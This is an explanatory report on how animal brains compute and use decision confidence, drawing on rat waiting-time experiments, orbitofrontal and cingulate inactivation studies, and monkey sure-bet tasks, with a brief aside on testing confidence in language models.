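# How neural confidence signals are used by behavior, learning and dopamine, and whether use should be a test for confidence in language models

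## What decision confidence is and what it means for a signal to be used

Decision confidence is a decider's estimate of the probability that a choice it has made is correct. Neuroscientists study it in people, monkeys and rats. Rats cannot describe how sure they are, so experimenters have to design tasks in which a rat's confidence changes what it does.

Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014) used one such task in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*. A thirsty rat pokes its nose into a central port and sniffs a mixture of two odors, A and B, which are mirror-image forms of the same alcohol. The correct choice is the left port if the mixture contains more A and the right port if it contains more B. Mixtures of 80:20 are easy, mixtures of 56:44 are hard, and for 50:50 mixtures the experimenters pick the rewarded port at random. The rat puts its nose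 into one of the side ports and must keep it there while it waits for water. After a correct choice, the water usually arrives between half a second and eight seconds later. After a wrong choice, no water arrives, and no sound or light signals the mistake.

When a rat has waited three seconds without getting water, the water may be late or may not be coming. The rat can keep waiting or give up and start a new trial, and the better choice depends on how likely it is to have picked the right port. The choice of port is the first-order decision, meaning the decision about the world, and confidence is about that decision.

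### A probability about one choice

Hangya, Sanders and Kepecs, in *A mathematical framework for statistical decision confidence*, write confidence as a conditional probability:

c = P(the choice is correct | percept, choice)

The percept is the rat's internal estimate of the odor mixture. Noise in the nose and brain makes it differ from the true mixture. The experimenter knows the true mixture and therefore whether the rat is right, but the rat can judge this only from its percept and its choice.

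In *Predicting the Accuracy of a Decision*, Fetsch, Kiani and Shadlen define accuracy as a frequency over many decisions and confidence as a degree of belief about a single decision, before any feedback. For an ideal decider, the two match. Hangya and colleagues prove that, on average, 80% of the choices such a decider makes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct, regardless of the form of the noise or the rule that turns readings into choices. This is because the decider, by definition, assigns a confidence of 0.8 only to combinations of reading and choice that are correct with probability 0.8. Real animals and people can be overconfident or underconfident.

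To get a number for a particular trial, Lak and colleagues use signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of decisions that rest on noisy readings. Let m′ be the rat's reading of the percentage of odor A, and let b be the boundary between the two answers, here 50. The rat goes to one port when m′ is above b and to the other when it is below. The noise has a standard deviation of σ. Then

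C = ½ [1 + erf( |m′ − b| / (σ√2) )]

where erf, the error function, converts a distance from the boundary into an area under the bell curve. A reading exactly on the boundary gives 0.5, a coin flip. Suppose σ is 10 percentage points. A reading of 55 lies half a σ from the boundary, and confidence is 0.69. A reading of 70 lies two σ away, and confidence is 0.98. The formula takes the noise to be bell-shaped and, implicitly, every mixture to be equally likely beforehand, which is only roughly true of a task with seven fixed mixtures.

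Averaged over many trials of mixed difficulty, decision confidence changes as the evidence gets stronger, rising when the choice is correct and falling when it is wrong.

Whether brains compute anything like the formula is a separate question. *Suprathreshold perceptual decisions constrain models of confidence* (Locke, Landy and Mamassian, 2022) sorts the proposals into three families. In the first, the observer calculates the probability of being correct from a full probability distribution. In the second, the observer uses only the strength of the evidence, and in the third, it uses rough cues in the stimulus that tend to go with being wrong. Researchers have rarely tested the families against each other. This would be hard to do in the odor task because, as long as σ stays fixed, a rat that used only the raw distance |m′ − b| would rank its trials in the same order as a rat that calculated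 the probability.

Fetsch and colleagues raise a different objection, that signal detection models leave out time. In many decisions, evidence accumulates over time, so the time taken to decide is also a clue to whether the answer is right. They accept that the simpler models may be adequate for tasks with little or no deliberation. The odor task seems to be one of these, since the rats sniffed for about the same time whatever the mixture.

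### Certainty, value and difficulty

Several quantities are correlated closely enough with confidence to be mistaken for it, including certainty about the stimulus. Suppose one rat smells odors with a σ of 2 points and gets a reading of 51, while a second rat has a σ of 10 and gets a reading of 70. The first rat's estimate of the mixture is five times more precise, but its reading is only half a σ from the boundary, so its confidence is 0.69 and the second rat's is 0.98. The first rat therefore has less reason to keep waiting, despite its better estimate of the odor.

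Meyniel, Sigman and Mainen (2015) conclude in *Confidence as Bayesian Probability* that the word "confidence" means little until someone specifies what it is about. A person can be confident in a perception, a memory or a choice, and these levels of confidence can differ even when they rest on the same evidence.

Confidence differs from the predicted value of a choice, which is the confidence in that choice multiplied by the learned value of the reward it would bring. If the experimenters doubled the size of the reward, predicted value would double and confidence would stay the same. But the reward in the odor task is always the same size, so confidence and predicted value rise and fall together, and a neuron that appears to follow confidence could be following predicted value instead. Only an experiment that varies the reward can distinguish them.

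Difficulty is a property of the stimulus, so two trials with the same 56:44 mixture are equally difficult. The noise differs between them, however, so the rat's reading of the mixture and its confidence differ too. No rat can beat chance on a 50:50 mixture, but Hangya and colleagues show that its average confidence should be 0.75. The rat does not know that it can only guess on this trial. Noise pushes its reading to one side or the other, sometimes a long way, and the resulting confidence spreads evenly between 0.5 and 1. The ideal decider's confidence still matches its accuracy over the whole mixed session, though not within this one mixture. This all depends on shuffling easy and hard trials together. If the experimenters ran the 50:50 mixtures in a block, the rat could learn that it was guessing, and its confidence should then drop to 0.5.

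Across trials with the same mixture, such as 56:44, choices made with higher confidence are correct more often, so confidence predicts the outcome better than difficulty alone can. *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks* describes a practical consequence for training a network to bet on its own choices. Standard supervised training needs a target output fixed in advance for each trial, but the right target for a bet depends on the network's internal state during the trial. The researchers therefore trained their network to maximize reward.

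### Measuring confidence without speech

People can rate their confidence in a judgment on a scale, or they can bet on the judgment. *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments* describes listeners who judged the pitch or location of a sound and then bet on each judgment. Their bets closely tracked the uncertainty that computer models of hearing assigned to the same sounds. Animals can bet too, provided they have to give something up to do so.

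The usual method with monkeys is the opt-out, which lets the animal decline the decision and take a certain reward that is smaller than the reward for a correct answer. Fetsch and colleagues describe a version in which monkeys judged whether a cloud of moving dots drifted left or right. On a random half of the trials, a third target, the "sure bet", appeared and offered the smaller reward. It appeared well after the dots had gone, so the monkey had to decide on the direction in every trial in case the sure bet never came.

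The monkey was more accurate on trials where it turned down the sure bet than on trials where the bet wasn't offered, even when the dots were identical. If it had simply opted out of hard-looking stimuli, it would have shown no such gain when the stimulus was the same. In the network version of the task, the sure reward was 0.7 of the full one, so the ideal policy is to take the sure reward whenever confidence is below 0.7. Under the formula above, this happens when the reading lies within about half a σ of the boundary.

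A second method lets the animal choose first and back out afterwards. Medical Xpress (2008) describes how Adam Kepecs and Zachary Mainen lengthened the delay before the reward in a rat odor task and let the rats abandon the trial and start another. Kepecs compared the rat to a driver who can't find a restaurant and must decide whether to turn around, which depends on how sure he was of his turn at the crossroads. This method records both a choice and a bet on that choice in the same trial, but the bet has only two values, stay or restart.

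Waiting time makes the bet a graded one. The rat in the opening example bets its time on its choice, and a surer rat should be willing to wait longer. Water ends the wait, so on an ordinary correct trial the experimenters can't tell how long the rat would have stayed. Lak and colleagues therefore used catch trials, in which they withheld the water on 10–15% of correct choices and timed the rat until it left. Wrong choices never bring water, so every error gives a full waiting time.

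The method also works with monkeys. In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, monkeys had to keep pressing their chosen picture for between 5.25 and 11.25 seconds before they received water. Reaction time, how quickly the animal chooses, is easier to measure, but *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence* reports that rats' waiting times reflected confidence much more faithfully than their reaction times did.

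Getting a choice and a graded bet on the same trial is stronger evidence than an opt-out alone, because an animal that opts out leaves no answer to score. It may have judged that it would probably be wrong, or it may have been drowsy or inattentive and have learned that the safe option yields more reward in that state. The second explanation requires no estimate of whether a particular choice is correct. With waiting times, the experimenter knows which port the rat chose, whether it was the right one and how much time the rat staked on it, and can test whether the rat waits longer after correct choices than after errors on the same mixture. A graded bet also avoids a difficult calibration. A yes-or-no bet is informative only if the payoffs put the switching point near the middle of the animal's range of confidence, and that point depends on how the animal weighs the possible outcomes, which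 nobody can measure directly.

Waiting time depends on the rat's confidence, but also on when it expects the water and what else it could be doing. Any model of the behavior has to include all three.

### Decoding a signal and using it

Suppose an experimenter records from a rat's brain and finds activity that increases when the rat is likely to be right. This activity is a decodable signal, meaning that the experimenter can read it out, whether or not the rat's brain uses it. It is easy for a signal to be decodable. With a flexible enough decoder, an experimenter could in principle estimate from retinal activity alone how likely a visual choice was to be correct, but few people would say the retina is confident.

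Meyniel and colleagues sketch a circuit in which a population of neurons represents a range of possible directions of motion, some more probable than others. The circuit reduces this range to a single answer, left or right. The spread of the range affects how robust the answer is to noise, but the output does not include it. Someone recording at the input could recover the spread, but a process that received only the answer would treat a lucky guess and a near certainty alike. For the rest of the brain to act on confidence, something has to extract it as a separate quantity and pass it on.

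A consumer is a process inside the system that changes with the confidence signal because of what the signal indicates. If a burst of activity made the rat twitch and lose its place at the port, the rat's waiting time would vary with the signal, but for a reason unrelated to whether it had chosen well. Learning and the decision to keep waiting are both plausible consumers. Learning often depends on the prediction error, the difference between the reward that arrives and the reward the animal predicted. If a rat uses its confidence to predict reward, the same drop of water should produce a larger prediction error after a doubtful choice than after a sure one.

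Experimenters can test whether a process depends on a brain region by inactivating the region, which means silencing it temporarily with a drug or light, and watching what changes. Lak and colleagues inactivated the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that carries predictions about outcomes, in rats. The rats chose as accurately as before, but their waiting times followed confidence much less closely. In *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Masset, Ott and colleagues argue that a neural confidence signal should predict behavior that confidence guides, and that to support self-monitoring it should inform more than one such behavior.

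Two rats could have identical neural recordings, in which the same neurons fire faster after choices that are likely to be correct. An experimenter could then decode confidence equally well from either rat. Suppose one rat waits nine seconds when the firing is fast and three when it is slow, while the other waits five seconds every time, learns equally from every reward and never restarts a trial. Only the first rat gives any sign of using the signal. A language model may also have such a signal with or without using it. An experimenter may be able to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right, even if that activity has no effect on whether the model answers or declines.

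## How confidence sets how long an animal waits for a reward

In 2008, Adam Kepecs, Zachary Mainen and their colleagues ran the odor task in two versions. In the first, they recorded from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex while rats sorted easy and hard mixtures. Medical Xpress reports that neurons there fired much more vigorously on hard trials than on easy ones, after the rat had decided but before it knew whether water was coming. Because firing rose as confidence fell, an experimenter could read a rat's confidence from these cells. The team also considered simpler explanations, such as that the neurons reflected how often each mixture had led to water, and found that confidence fitted the firing better.

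In the second version, which let rats abandon a trial and start another, they mostly gave up on trials where they had reason to be unsure. *Decision making, errors, and confidence in the brain* (Rolls, Grabenhorst and Deco, 2010) adds that a rat was more likely to abort when the decision it had just made was wrong. This pattern alone could mislead, because hard mixtures produce more errors, so a rat that had merely learned to give up on hard mixtures would also abort more often after wrong choices. Comparing right and wrong choices about the same mixture avoids this problem.

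Earlier work had found a neural signal and a behavior that both followed confidence, but no evidence that the behavior depended on the signal. To look for that evidence, Lak and colleagues replaced the choice between staying and restarting with a measured waiting time, worked out how long an ideal decider would wait, and then silenced the orbitofrontal cortex to see how this affected waiting.

### When an ideal rat would leave

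At every moment in the port, the rat can weigh how soon water is likely to arrive if it stays against what it could earn by leaving. Let C be the rat's confidence, as before, and let τ be the time constant of the delays (1.5 seconds). Let κ be the average number of rewards per second that the rat earns over the whole session, which is the rate it gives up by staying.

Lak and colleagues drew the delays from an exponential distribution, so if water was coming, it was as likely to arrive in the next instant after five seconds of waiting as after one. A rat that was certain it had chosen correctly would therefore have no more reason to leave as time passed. But rats are not certain, so each second without water is a little more evidence that they chose the wrong port.

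How much evidence follows from Bayes' theorem. The chance that the rat chose correctly and the water has still not come after t seconds is C × e^(−t/τ). The chance that the rat chose wrongly, in which case no water will ever come, is 1 − C. So after t dry seconds, the probability that water is still on its way is

p(t) = C e^(−t/τ) / (1 − C + C e^(−t/τ))

If water is on its way, it arrives at a rate of 1/τ per second. The rate of reward that the rat should expect at time t is therefore

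ρ(t) = p(t) / τ

A rat with a confidence of 0.9 starts out expecting 0.6 rewards per second. After 1.5 seconds without water, its probability has dropped to 0.77 and its expected rate to 0.51. After three seconds, these are 0.55 and 0.37. The rat should leave when the expected rate falls to κ, because from then on it would do better, on average, by starting again. Setting ρ(t) equal to κ and solving for t gives the best waiting time:

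WT = τ ln[ (C / (1 − C)) × (1 − κτ) / (κτ) ]

Suppose the rat earns one reward every five seconds, so that κ is 0.2 per second. Then κτ is 0.3, and the second fraction is 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. With a confidence of 0.6, the first fraction is 1.5, and the rat should wait 1.5 × ln(3.5), about 1.9 seconds. With a confidence of 0.9, the first fraction is 9, and the wait is 1.5 × ln(21), about 4.6 seconds. In both cases the rat leaves when the probability that water is still coming has fallen to 0.3, which takes longer when the rat starts out more confident.

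The quantity C/(1 − C) is the odds of being right, which are 9 to 1 for a confidence of 0.9. Each second without water multiplies these odds by the same factor, 0.51 for a τ of 1.5 seconds, so they roughly halve every second. The waiting time is how long the odds take to fall to the leaving point, here 3 to 7. Odds of 9 to 1 have to shrink 21-fold, and odds of 1.5 to 1 only 3.5-fold. The number of halvings needed grows with the logarithm of the starting odds, so waiting time follows the log odds of being right and not the probability itself. Equal steps in confidence therefore add different amounts of time. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.6 seconds to the best wait, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 1.2.

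If the opportunity cost κ doubles to 0.4 per second, the rat with a confidence of 0.6 should leave at once and the rat with a confidence of 0.9 should wait 2.7 seconds, which leaves the gap between them unchanged at 2.7 seconds. A change in what else the animal could be doing therefore shifts all waits by the same amount (until some reach zero), while confidence spreads them apart. An experimenter who finds that a drug shortens waiting can use this difference to investigate what the drug changed.

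The formula leaves out the half-second minimum delay and the eight-second maximum. It also treats the chance of getting water as equal to the chance of being right, although correct choices on catch trials earned nothing, so even a rat certain of the odor could be only 85–90% sure of getting water. These simplifications shouldn't change the order of the waits much, because a more confident rat still has a better chance of water, but they mean the formula can't reliably convert a waiting time into a precise confidence value.

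### Ten rats against the rule

Lak and colleagues trained ten rats for six to eight weeks and collected 68,243 trials. To compare a rat with the ideal, they estimated two numbers for it. They estimated the first, σ, the noise in the rat's reading of the odor, from its choices alone. It was about 18 percentage points, so a reading of 55% odor A gives a confidence of about 0.6 and a reading of 73% gives 0.9. They chose the second, κ, so that the model's overall spread of waiting times matched the rat's. They also assumed, from earlier work on animal timing, that a rat's sense of elapsed time is off by about 30% of the interval.

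Neither estimate used information about which waits followed right choices and which followed wrong ones, so the model's three predictions about that were real tests.

For any mixture, choices followed by long waits should be correct more often than choices followed by short waits. The researchers split each rat's trials at the 70th percentile of waiting time. In all ten rats, accuracy rose more steeply with the purity of the mixture on the long-wait trials than on the short-wait trials. The difference was clearest for mixtures of medium difficulty. It can only be small for the hardest and easiest mixtures, because no rat can beat chance on a 50:50 mixture and rats are rarely wrong about an 80:20 one.

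Accuracy should also rise steadily with waiting time when all mixtures are pooled, and it did, from chance after the shortest waits to nearly perfect after the longest.

The third and least intuitive prediction is that as mixtures get easier, rats should wait longer after correct choices and less long after wrong ones. For a rat to make an error on a mixture of 80% odor A, noise must push the reading down by more than 30 points, across the boundary at 50. Noise that large is rare, and it usually carries the reading only just past the boundary, where confidence is low. On a 56:44 mixture, a push of just over 6 points is enough for an error, so the reading can easily land well past the boundary, where the rat is fairly confident in its wrong choice. The rats' average waits matched this prediction.

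This last result answers the worry about the 2008 rats. A rat that had memorized how often each mixture led to water, and set its waiting time accordingly, would wait equally long after right and wrong choices about the same mixture. The rats did not, so their waiting time depended on something that varied from trial to trial within one mixture and was correlated with being right.

The previous trial also affected how long rats waited. Seven of the ten rats waited longer after a correct choice, and in five the length of the previous wait mattered. One would expect these effects if rats keep updating their estimate of when water tends to arrive. Averaged over the group, the effects were too small to be statistically significant, and they made waits longer or shorter without changing how waits depended on confidence.

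### Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex

To test whether the waiting depended on the orbitofrontal cortex, Lak and colleagues implanted thin tubes in the brains of nine rats and used them to inject muscimol, a drug that quiets nearby neurons for the length of a session. On alternate days the rats got salt water or nothing, and the researchers pooled these two conditions as the control because they gave the same results. They later sliced the brains and found that the tubes were in the right place, the lateral and ventrolateral parts of the orbitofrontal cortex, in four rats. The main results come from these four.

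Accuracy did not fall, and the average wait changed in only one of the four rats. But waiting was less closely linked to confidence. Longer waits no longer went with more accurate choices, and waits on correct and wrong trials diverged less in all four rats. The rats left sooner after correct choices than in control sessions and stayed longer after wrong ones.

The researchers also used a single index to measure how well waiting time distinguished correct from wrong trials. It is based on how often a rat waited longer on a randomly chosen correct trial than on a randomly chosen wrong trial with an equally difficult mixture. This proportion would be one half if waiting time carried no information about accuracy, and 1 if it predicted accuracy perfectly. The researchers rescaled the proportion to run from 0 to 1, and muscimol lowered the index in all four rats.

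Five rats with misplaced tubes provided a useful comparison. In three of them the tubes sat too far to the side, and muscimol changed neither accuracy nor waiting. In the other two the drug also reached the piriform cortex, which processes smells, and these rats became worse at telling the odors apart. So a drug injection in this part of the brain does not always disturb waiting, and the task was sensitive enough to show a loss of accuracy when there was one. This sensitivity matters because the claim that orbitofrontal silencing spares the choice depends on finding no difference in accuracy in four rats, which would otherwise be weak evidence. Those four rats contributed over 35,000 trials, which makes a large hidden effect on accuracy unlikely in these individuals, but they may not be representative of rats in general.

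The experiment shows that confidence-guided waiting needs the orbitofrontal cortex and the odor choice does not, but it doesn't show where confidence comes from. Muscimol would produce the same behavior whether the region computed confidence, received it from elsewhere, or turned an intact estimate of confidence into a decision about when to stop waiting. Lak and colleagues think it likely that regions involved in the perceptual decision compute choice and confidence together and pass confidence on to the orbitofrontal cortex. Because the drug quiets all the neurons it reaches, the experiment also can't show that the particular cells whose firing follows confidence are responsible for the effect.

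### Confidence or expected reward

A reasonable objection is that waiting time measures expected reward, and that confidence is an interpretation the experimenters add. The rat in this task wants water, and the waiting rule is about when to expect it.

Lak and colleagues reply that in this task a rat cannot accurately predict reward without estimating whether it chose correctly. The size of the drop and the distribution of delays never change, so water is more likely on one trial than another only when the rat is more likely to have chosen the correct port. The rat acts on expected reward, which varies between trials because the rat's confidence varies.

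This reply seems right about behavior, and it depends on the divergence between correct and wrong trials. Over weeks of training, a rat might have learned how often each *percept* of the odor led to water, without calculating any probabilities. The waiting data could not distinguish this rat from one that did calculate them. But the learned value would still be an estimate of how likely the rat's choice was to be correct, given the percept, and that is all that decision confidence means here.

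The reply is less conclusive about the role of the orbitofrontal cortex. The reward never varied, so the region could have been receiving predicted value, which is confidence multiplied by the value of the reward. Silencing it would then have weakened the link between waiting and accuracy just as it would if the region received confidence alone.

Another version of the objection is that muscimol reduced the rats' expectation of reward or their motivation to wait for it. The evidence against this version is clearer. A less motivated rat would give up earlier on all trials, but the rats given muscimol gave up earlier only after correct choices. They waited longer after wrong ones, and their average wait did not change.

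The objection is right that time spent at a port doesn't by itself prove confidence. In *Temporal dynamics of choice behavior in rats and humans*, rats and people learned by trial and error that one option was rewarded more often than another. Both then spent longer on that option, the rats at a drinking spout and the people holding down a key. The paper treats these durations as measures of choice confidence. In this report's terms, they reflect a reward probability learned from past outcomes, which an animal can have without judging whether it has just read an ambiguous stimulus correctly. Waiting time measures decision confidence only if it differs between right and wrong choices when the stimulus and the reward are the same.

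### Patience and the amygdala

*Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence* reports a 2019 experiment by Stolyarova and colleagues that helps distinguish waiting less overall from matching the wait less closely to the chance of being right. Rats looked at a striped patch partly hidden by visual noise and touched one side of a screen if the stripes were horizontal and the other if they were vertical. Then they waited for a sugar pellet, which followed 70% of correct choices after an average delay of eight seconds. From two seconds after the choice, the rat could give up and start a new trial. On average, rats waited 4.7 seconds longer after correct choices than after wrong ones.

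The researchers used a virus to make neurons in one of two regions produce an artificial receptor. They then quieted those neurons for a session by injecting a drug that acts on the receptor. They targeted the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, in seven rats, and the basolateral amygdala, a deeper structure involved in learning about rewards, in eight. Quieting either region did not change the rats' accuracy or reaction times.

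Silencing the amygdala made rats give up 4.6 seconds earlier on average, by a similar amount whether the picture was clear or noisy, so they still waited longer after clearer pictures. The waiting rule predicts a similar shift in all waits when the opportunity cost rises, and the researchers interpreted the shift as impatience. Silencing the anterior cingulate made rats wait 3.5 seconds longer on average, and the clarity of the picture largely stopped affecting how long they waited, although waits on correct trials still rose somewhat with clarity.

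To check the link between waiting time and accuracy, the researchers calculated metacognitive efficiency, which compares how well an animal's waiting times separate its right choices from its wrong ones with how well it tells the stimuli apart. Metacognitive efficiency fell by 0.24 when they silenced the anterior cingulate and did not change significantly when they silenced the amygdala. So silencing the amygdala affected patience, while silencing the anterior cingulate affected confidence itself or the animal's use of it in deciding how long to wait.

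The effect of clarity is weaker support for a confidence reading than the gap between right and wrong choices or the drop in efficiency. In these rats, waits after wrong choices got longer as the picture became clearer, whereas in the odor task they got shorter as the choice became easier. The stimuli may well explain the difference. Stolyarova and colleagues cite theoretical work in which the odor task's diverging pattern disappears under some kinds of stimuli and noise, and they varied the picture's contrast and signal-to-noise ratio together, a condition under which earlier researchers had seen the pattern fail. But the experiment still lacks the evidence that did most to rule out simpler accounts of the odor task, and a rat that waited longer for any clear picture, whether its choice was right or wrong, would produce part of the same data. The correlation between accuracy and waiting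 time was also practically zero (0.02) at the noisiest level and only 0.19 at the two clearer levels.

The researchers also suggest that a rat with a silenced anterior cingulate may fall back on a typical wait of around 15 seconds instead of adjusting its wait to the evidence. They see the same loss of variation in the rats given muscimol in the odor task. If that is right, both frontal regions help adjust waiting to the quality of a decision, but it is unclear what each contributes. The two experiments differ in the sense involved, the method of silencing and the length of the delays, so comparing the sizes of their effects would mean little.

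### Serotonin lengthens waiting without any choice to be sure of

Stimulating serotonin neurons also makes animals wait longer for a reward. In *Serotonergic projections to the orbitofrontal and medial prefrontal cortices differentially modulate waiting*, Miyazaki, Miyazaki and colleagues (2020) used mice whose serotonin neurons responded to blue light. A mouse poked its nose into one hole until it heard a tone, then moved to another and waited for food. Food came on 75% of trials, and the researchers timed how long the mice waited on the other 25%.

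Stimulating serotonin nerve endings in the orbitofrontal cortex with light made the mice wait longer in every condition. When food always came after six seconds, they waited 12.0 seconds with stimulation and 10.7 without. When it came after two, six or ten seconds at random, they waited 16.7 seconds with stimulation and 13.8 without. In the medial prefrontal cortex, the same stimulation lengthened waiting only when the timing of the food was uncertain. In the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain associated with reward, it had no effect. Each comparison used five mice.

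In the researchers' model, serotonin raises the animal's prior estimate that food will come. That would fit the waiting rule, where a higher starting probability means a longer wait. But the mice had made no judgment that could be right or wrong. The chance of food was 75% on every trial, and the mice perceived nothing that made one trial more promising than another. When Miyazaki and colleagues write that stimulation works best when animals have high "confidence in future rewards", they mean a general expectation of food. Their experiment measures patience, and it shows that an input to the orbitofrontal cortex can lengthen waiting when no decision confidence is involved. Testing whether serotonin also changes how well waiting separates right choices from wrong ones would require a task with both choices and waiting.

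### Neurons that fire when the rat gives up

None of the silencing experiments shows how confidence formed at the moment of choice determines when a rat leaves several seconds later. Ott (2021), in *Orbitofrontalkortex-Netzwerke verantwortlich für Entscheidungssicherheit*, a final report to the German Research Foundation, describes recordings that begin to show how this happens. As in the odor task, Ott's rats chose between ports based on a stimulus and then waited. They waited for close to the time that would earn them the most reward.

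Ott found that orbitofrontal neurons fell into a few types according to when they fired. Many signaled confidence immediately after the choice, whichever sense the rat had used to make it. In some, activity rose during the wait and predicted how long the rat would stay. Others were quiet for most of the wait and fired sharply just before the rat left.

Ott then asked what types of neuron these were. In a genetically modified strain of rats, he could use responses to light to identify one type, the inhibitory neurons that contain the protein parvalbumin, which reduce the activity of nearby neurons. Many of them became active just when the rats stopped waiting. Ott takes this as evidence that a specialized circuit connects confidence to the decision to leave. He had hoped to study neurons that project to the brainstem in the same way, but technical difficulties prevented this.

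We would expect a sequence like this if the region converted confidence into departure: a signal at the moment of choice, a ramp that climbs while the rat waits, and a burst when it leaves. But the evidence that the burst causes the rat to leave is correlational. Ott did not silence or activate the parvalbumin cells, so their firing could cause the departure or follow from a decision made elsewhere. He also notes that the cells encoded the outcome of the trial, so they might register the end of the wait without helping to cause it. The obvious next experiment would be to make the cells fire early and see whether the rat leaves early.

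### Waiting before the decision

A mouse study from August 2026, *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to context-dependent timing under ambiguity* (Marmur, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026), also connects the orbitofrontal cortex with waiting, but a different kind of waiting. The mice heard a stream of sound in 0.2-second steps. At first, each step randomly contained either a beep or silence. At an unannounced point the beep became continuous. Mice that licked the spout after that point got water, while those that licked earlier got a seven-second timeout.

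The researchers varied how often stray beeps occurred, in blocks of 30 to 50 trials. When the probability of a beep was 0.2, three in a row occurred by chance less than 1% of the time, so a sound of that length was a good sign that water was available. When the probability was 0.8, three in a row occurred about half the time, so the same sound was very weak evidence of water. The 15 mice waited longer before licking in blocks where the beeps were less reliable, and began to adjust within two trials of a new block.

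Mice in this task wait longer when they are less certain, whereas rats in the odor task wait less, because the two animals wait at different points in the decision. The rat has already made a choice it can't change, and it risks its time on that choice being right. The mouse is still gathering evidence before it commits, and how long it listens depends on how much it trusts the cue. When it finally licks, it may be equally confident in both kinds of block. Its waiting time therefore reflects cue reliability and timing, and a long wait should not be read as high confidence.

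Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex with muscimol reduced this adjustment. In eight mice, response times peaked at about the same point no matter how reliable the beeps were, and in the less reliable blocks more of the licks seemed unconnected to the sound. Six other mice behaved similarly without muscimol when the researchers changed the task so that listening longer brought no benefit. The effects of silencing were also less specific than in the odor task. The mice licked less overall, responded more erratically within a block and reacted more strongly to whether they had just received water. Marmur and colleagues cannot tell whether the mice lost track of the current block, failed to keep responding to it in a consistent way, or knew how reliable the beeps were but could not act on it. They also warn that the drug may have spread to neighboring tissue.

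These results complicate the findings in rats. Mice needed the orbitofrontal cortex to fit their timing to something they could only infer, in a task with no completed choice to be confident about. The region may help animals fit their timing to hidden facts in general, including whether they picked the right port. Lak and colleagues took a similar view in 2014, placing confidence within a broader role for the orbitofrontal cortex in predicting, on the spot, outcomes that an animal must infer because it cannot remember them.

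## How confidence governs opting out and changes of strategy

Waiting time is a graded response to confidence. An animal can also act on its confidence by declining to gamble on a choice, or by changing how it makes the next one.

### When to take the sure reward

Suppose a correct answer earns a monkey 10 drops of juice, a wrong answer earns nothing, and a sure option earns 8 drops. A monkey with a confidence of 0.9 can expect 9 drops on average from answering, so it should answer. With a confidence of 0.7 it can expect only 7, and it should take the sure 8. In general, it should opt out when

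C × (large reward) < (sure reward)

Here the switching point is a confidence of 0.8. Penalties for errors raise it. If a wrong answer also brings a time-out that the monkey dislikes as much as losing 2 drops, the monkey should opt out when its confidence is below 0.83.

Following the rule earns a monkey more because its confidence varies even when the stimulus stays the same. For example, a faint pattern of moving dots might leave the monkey with an accurate confidence of 0.6 on half of its showings and 0.9 on the other half. A monkey that always answers is right 75% of the time and earns 7.5 drops per trial. A monkey that recognizes the pattern as hard, but treats all its showings alike, does best by taking the sure 8 drops every time. A monkey that uses its confidence takes 8 drops on the low-confidence showings and averages 9 on the others, for an overall average of 8.5. It is also right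 on 90% of the trials it answers, compared with 75% if it could not opt out, and experimenters look for this rise in accuracy.

### Two monkeys and a third target

Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, tested two rhesus monkeys on the sure-bet task with moving dots. The dots appeared for 0.1 to 0.9 seconds. The sure target gave about 80% as much reward as a correct answer, and errors led to a brief time-out.

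The monkeys took the sure bet more often when the motion was weak or brief. When they turned it down, their accuracy rose, as expected, at almost every motion strength and duration, and on exact repeats of a dot pattern.

Kiani and Shadlen also recorded from 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, a part of the parietal cortex that is active when a monkey plans an eye movement. Each neuron fires before movements to one part of the screen, and the researchers put one of the two direction targets there. While the monkey watched the dots, firing rose before choices of that target and fell before choices of the opposite one. On trials where the monkey later took the sure bet, firing was between these two levels even before the sure target appeared, when the monkey could not yet know whether there would be one.

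The firing rate was intermediate on many of these individual trials, not just on average. If the monkey had been certain of "left" on half of the trials and certain of "right" on the other half, high and low firing rates would have averaged out to the same middle value, but the rates on individual trials would have been widely scattered around it. They were significantly less scattered than such a mixture would be.

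The relationship also held from trial to trial. The further a neuron's firing was from its own average just before the sure target appeared, the less likely the monkey was to opt out. The difference was less than ten percentage points, about what one would expect from a single cell in a large population. It persisted after the researchers subtracted the effects of motion strength and direction, and on trials with identical dots.

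In Kiani and Shadlen's model, the brain keeps a running total v of the evidence for one direction over the other, and what the monkey should believe depends on both v and the time t spent gathering that evidence. The monkey doesn't know how strong the motion is, so it has to average over the possible strengths. If the total is high early on, the motion is probably strong and the total reliable. If it takes longer to reach the same level, the motion is probably weak, and noise could more easily have produced the total.

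In a simplified example, the motion is equally likely to be weak or strong, and pushes the total towards the true direction by 0.5 or 2 units per second, while noise adds a variance of 1 per second. A total of 0.8 gives a confidence of 0.86 after 0.2 seconds, but only 0.77 after 0.9 seconds. If the sure reward is worth 80% of the large one, the monkey should answer at 0.2 seconds and opt out at 0.9 seconds.

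### Other reasons to opt out

A monkey could take the sure bet without estimating whether its choice was right, because it may have learned that choices about weak motion are seldom rewarded. The gain in accuracy with identical dots rules this out as a full explanation.

Lapses of attention are harder to rule out. A monkey that wasn't paying attention to the dots would probably answer wrongly, and it could learn to opt out whenever it felt drowsy. Its accuracy on the trials it did answer would then rise even with identical dots, so the repeated patterns don't rule out lapses. But the monkey can't tell how strong the motion will be before it begins, so lapses should be about as common with strong motion as with weak, whereas the rate of opting out differed greatly between the two.

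A monkey that avoided weak motion and also chose the safe option when drowsy might pass both tests. The parietal recordings are some evidence against this explanation. How quickly firing rose or fell while the monkey watched the dots helped predict whether it would opt out, even after the researchers controlled for motion strength. But a complete lapse of attention would also leave firing near the middle, so lapses may still explain some of the opt-outs.

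*Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* found the same behavior in two more monkeys. The researchers also used light to suppress neurons in area MT, a part of the visual cortex that responds to motion. This temporarily biased both the monkeys' judgments of direction and their confidence. We would expect this if the bet depends on the same evidence as the choice, but not if it depends on drowsiness or a habit of avoiding weak motion.

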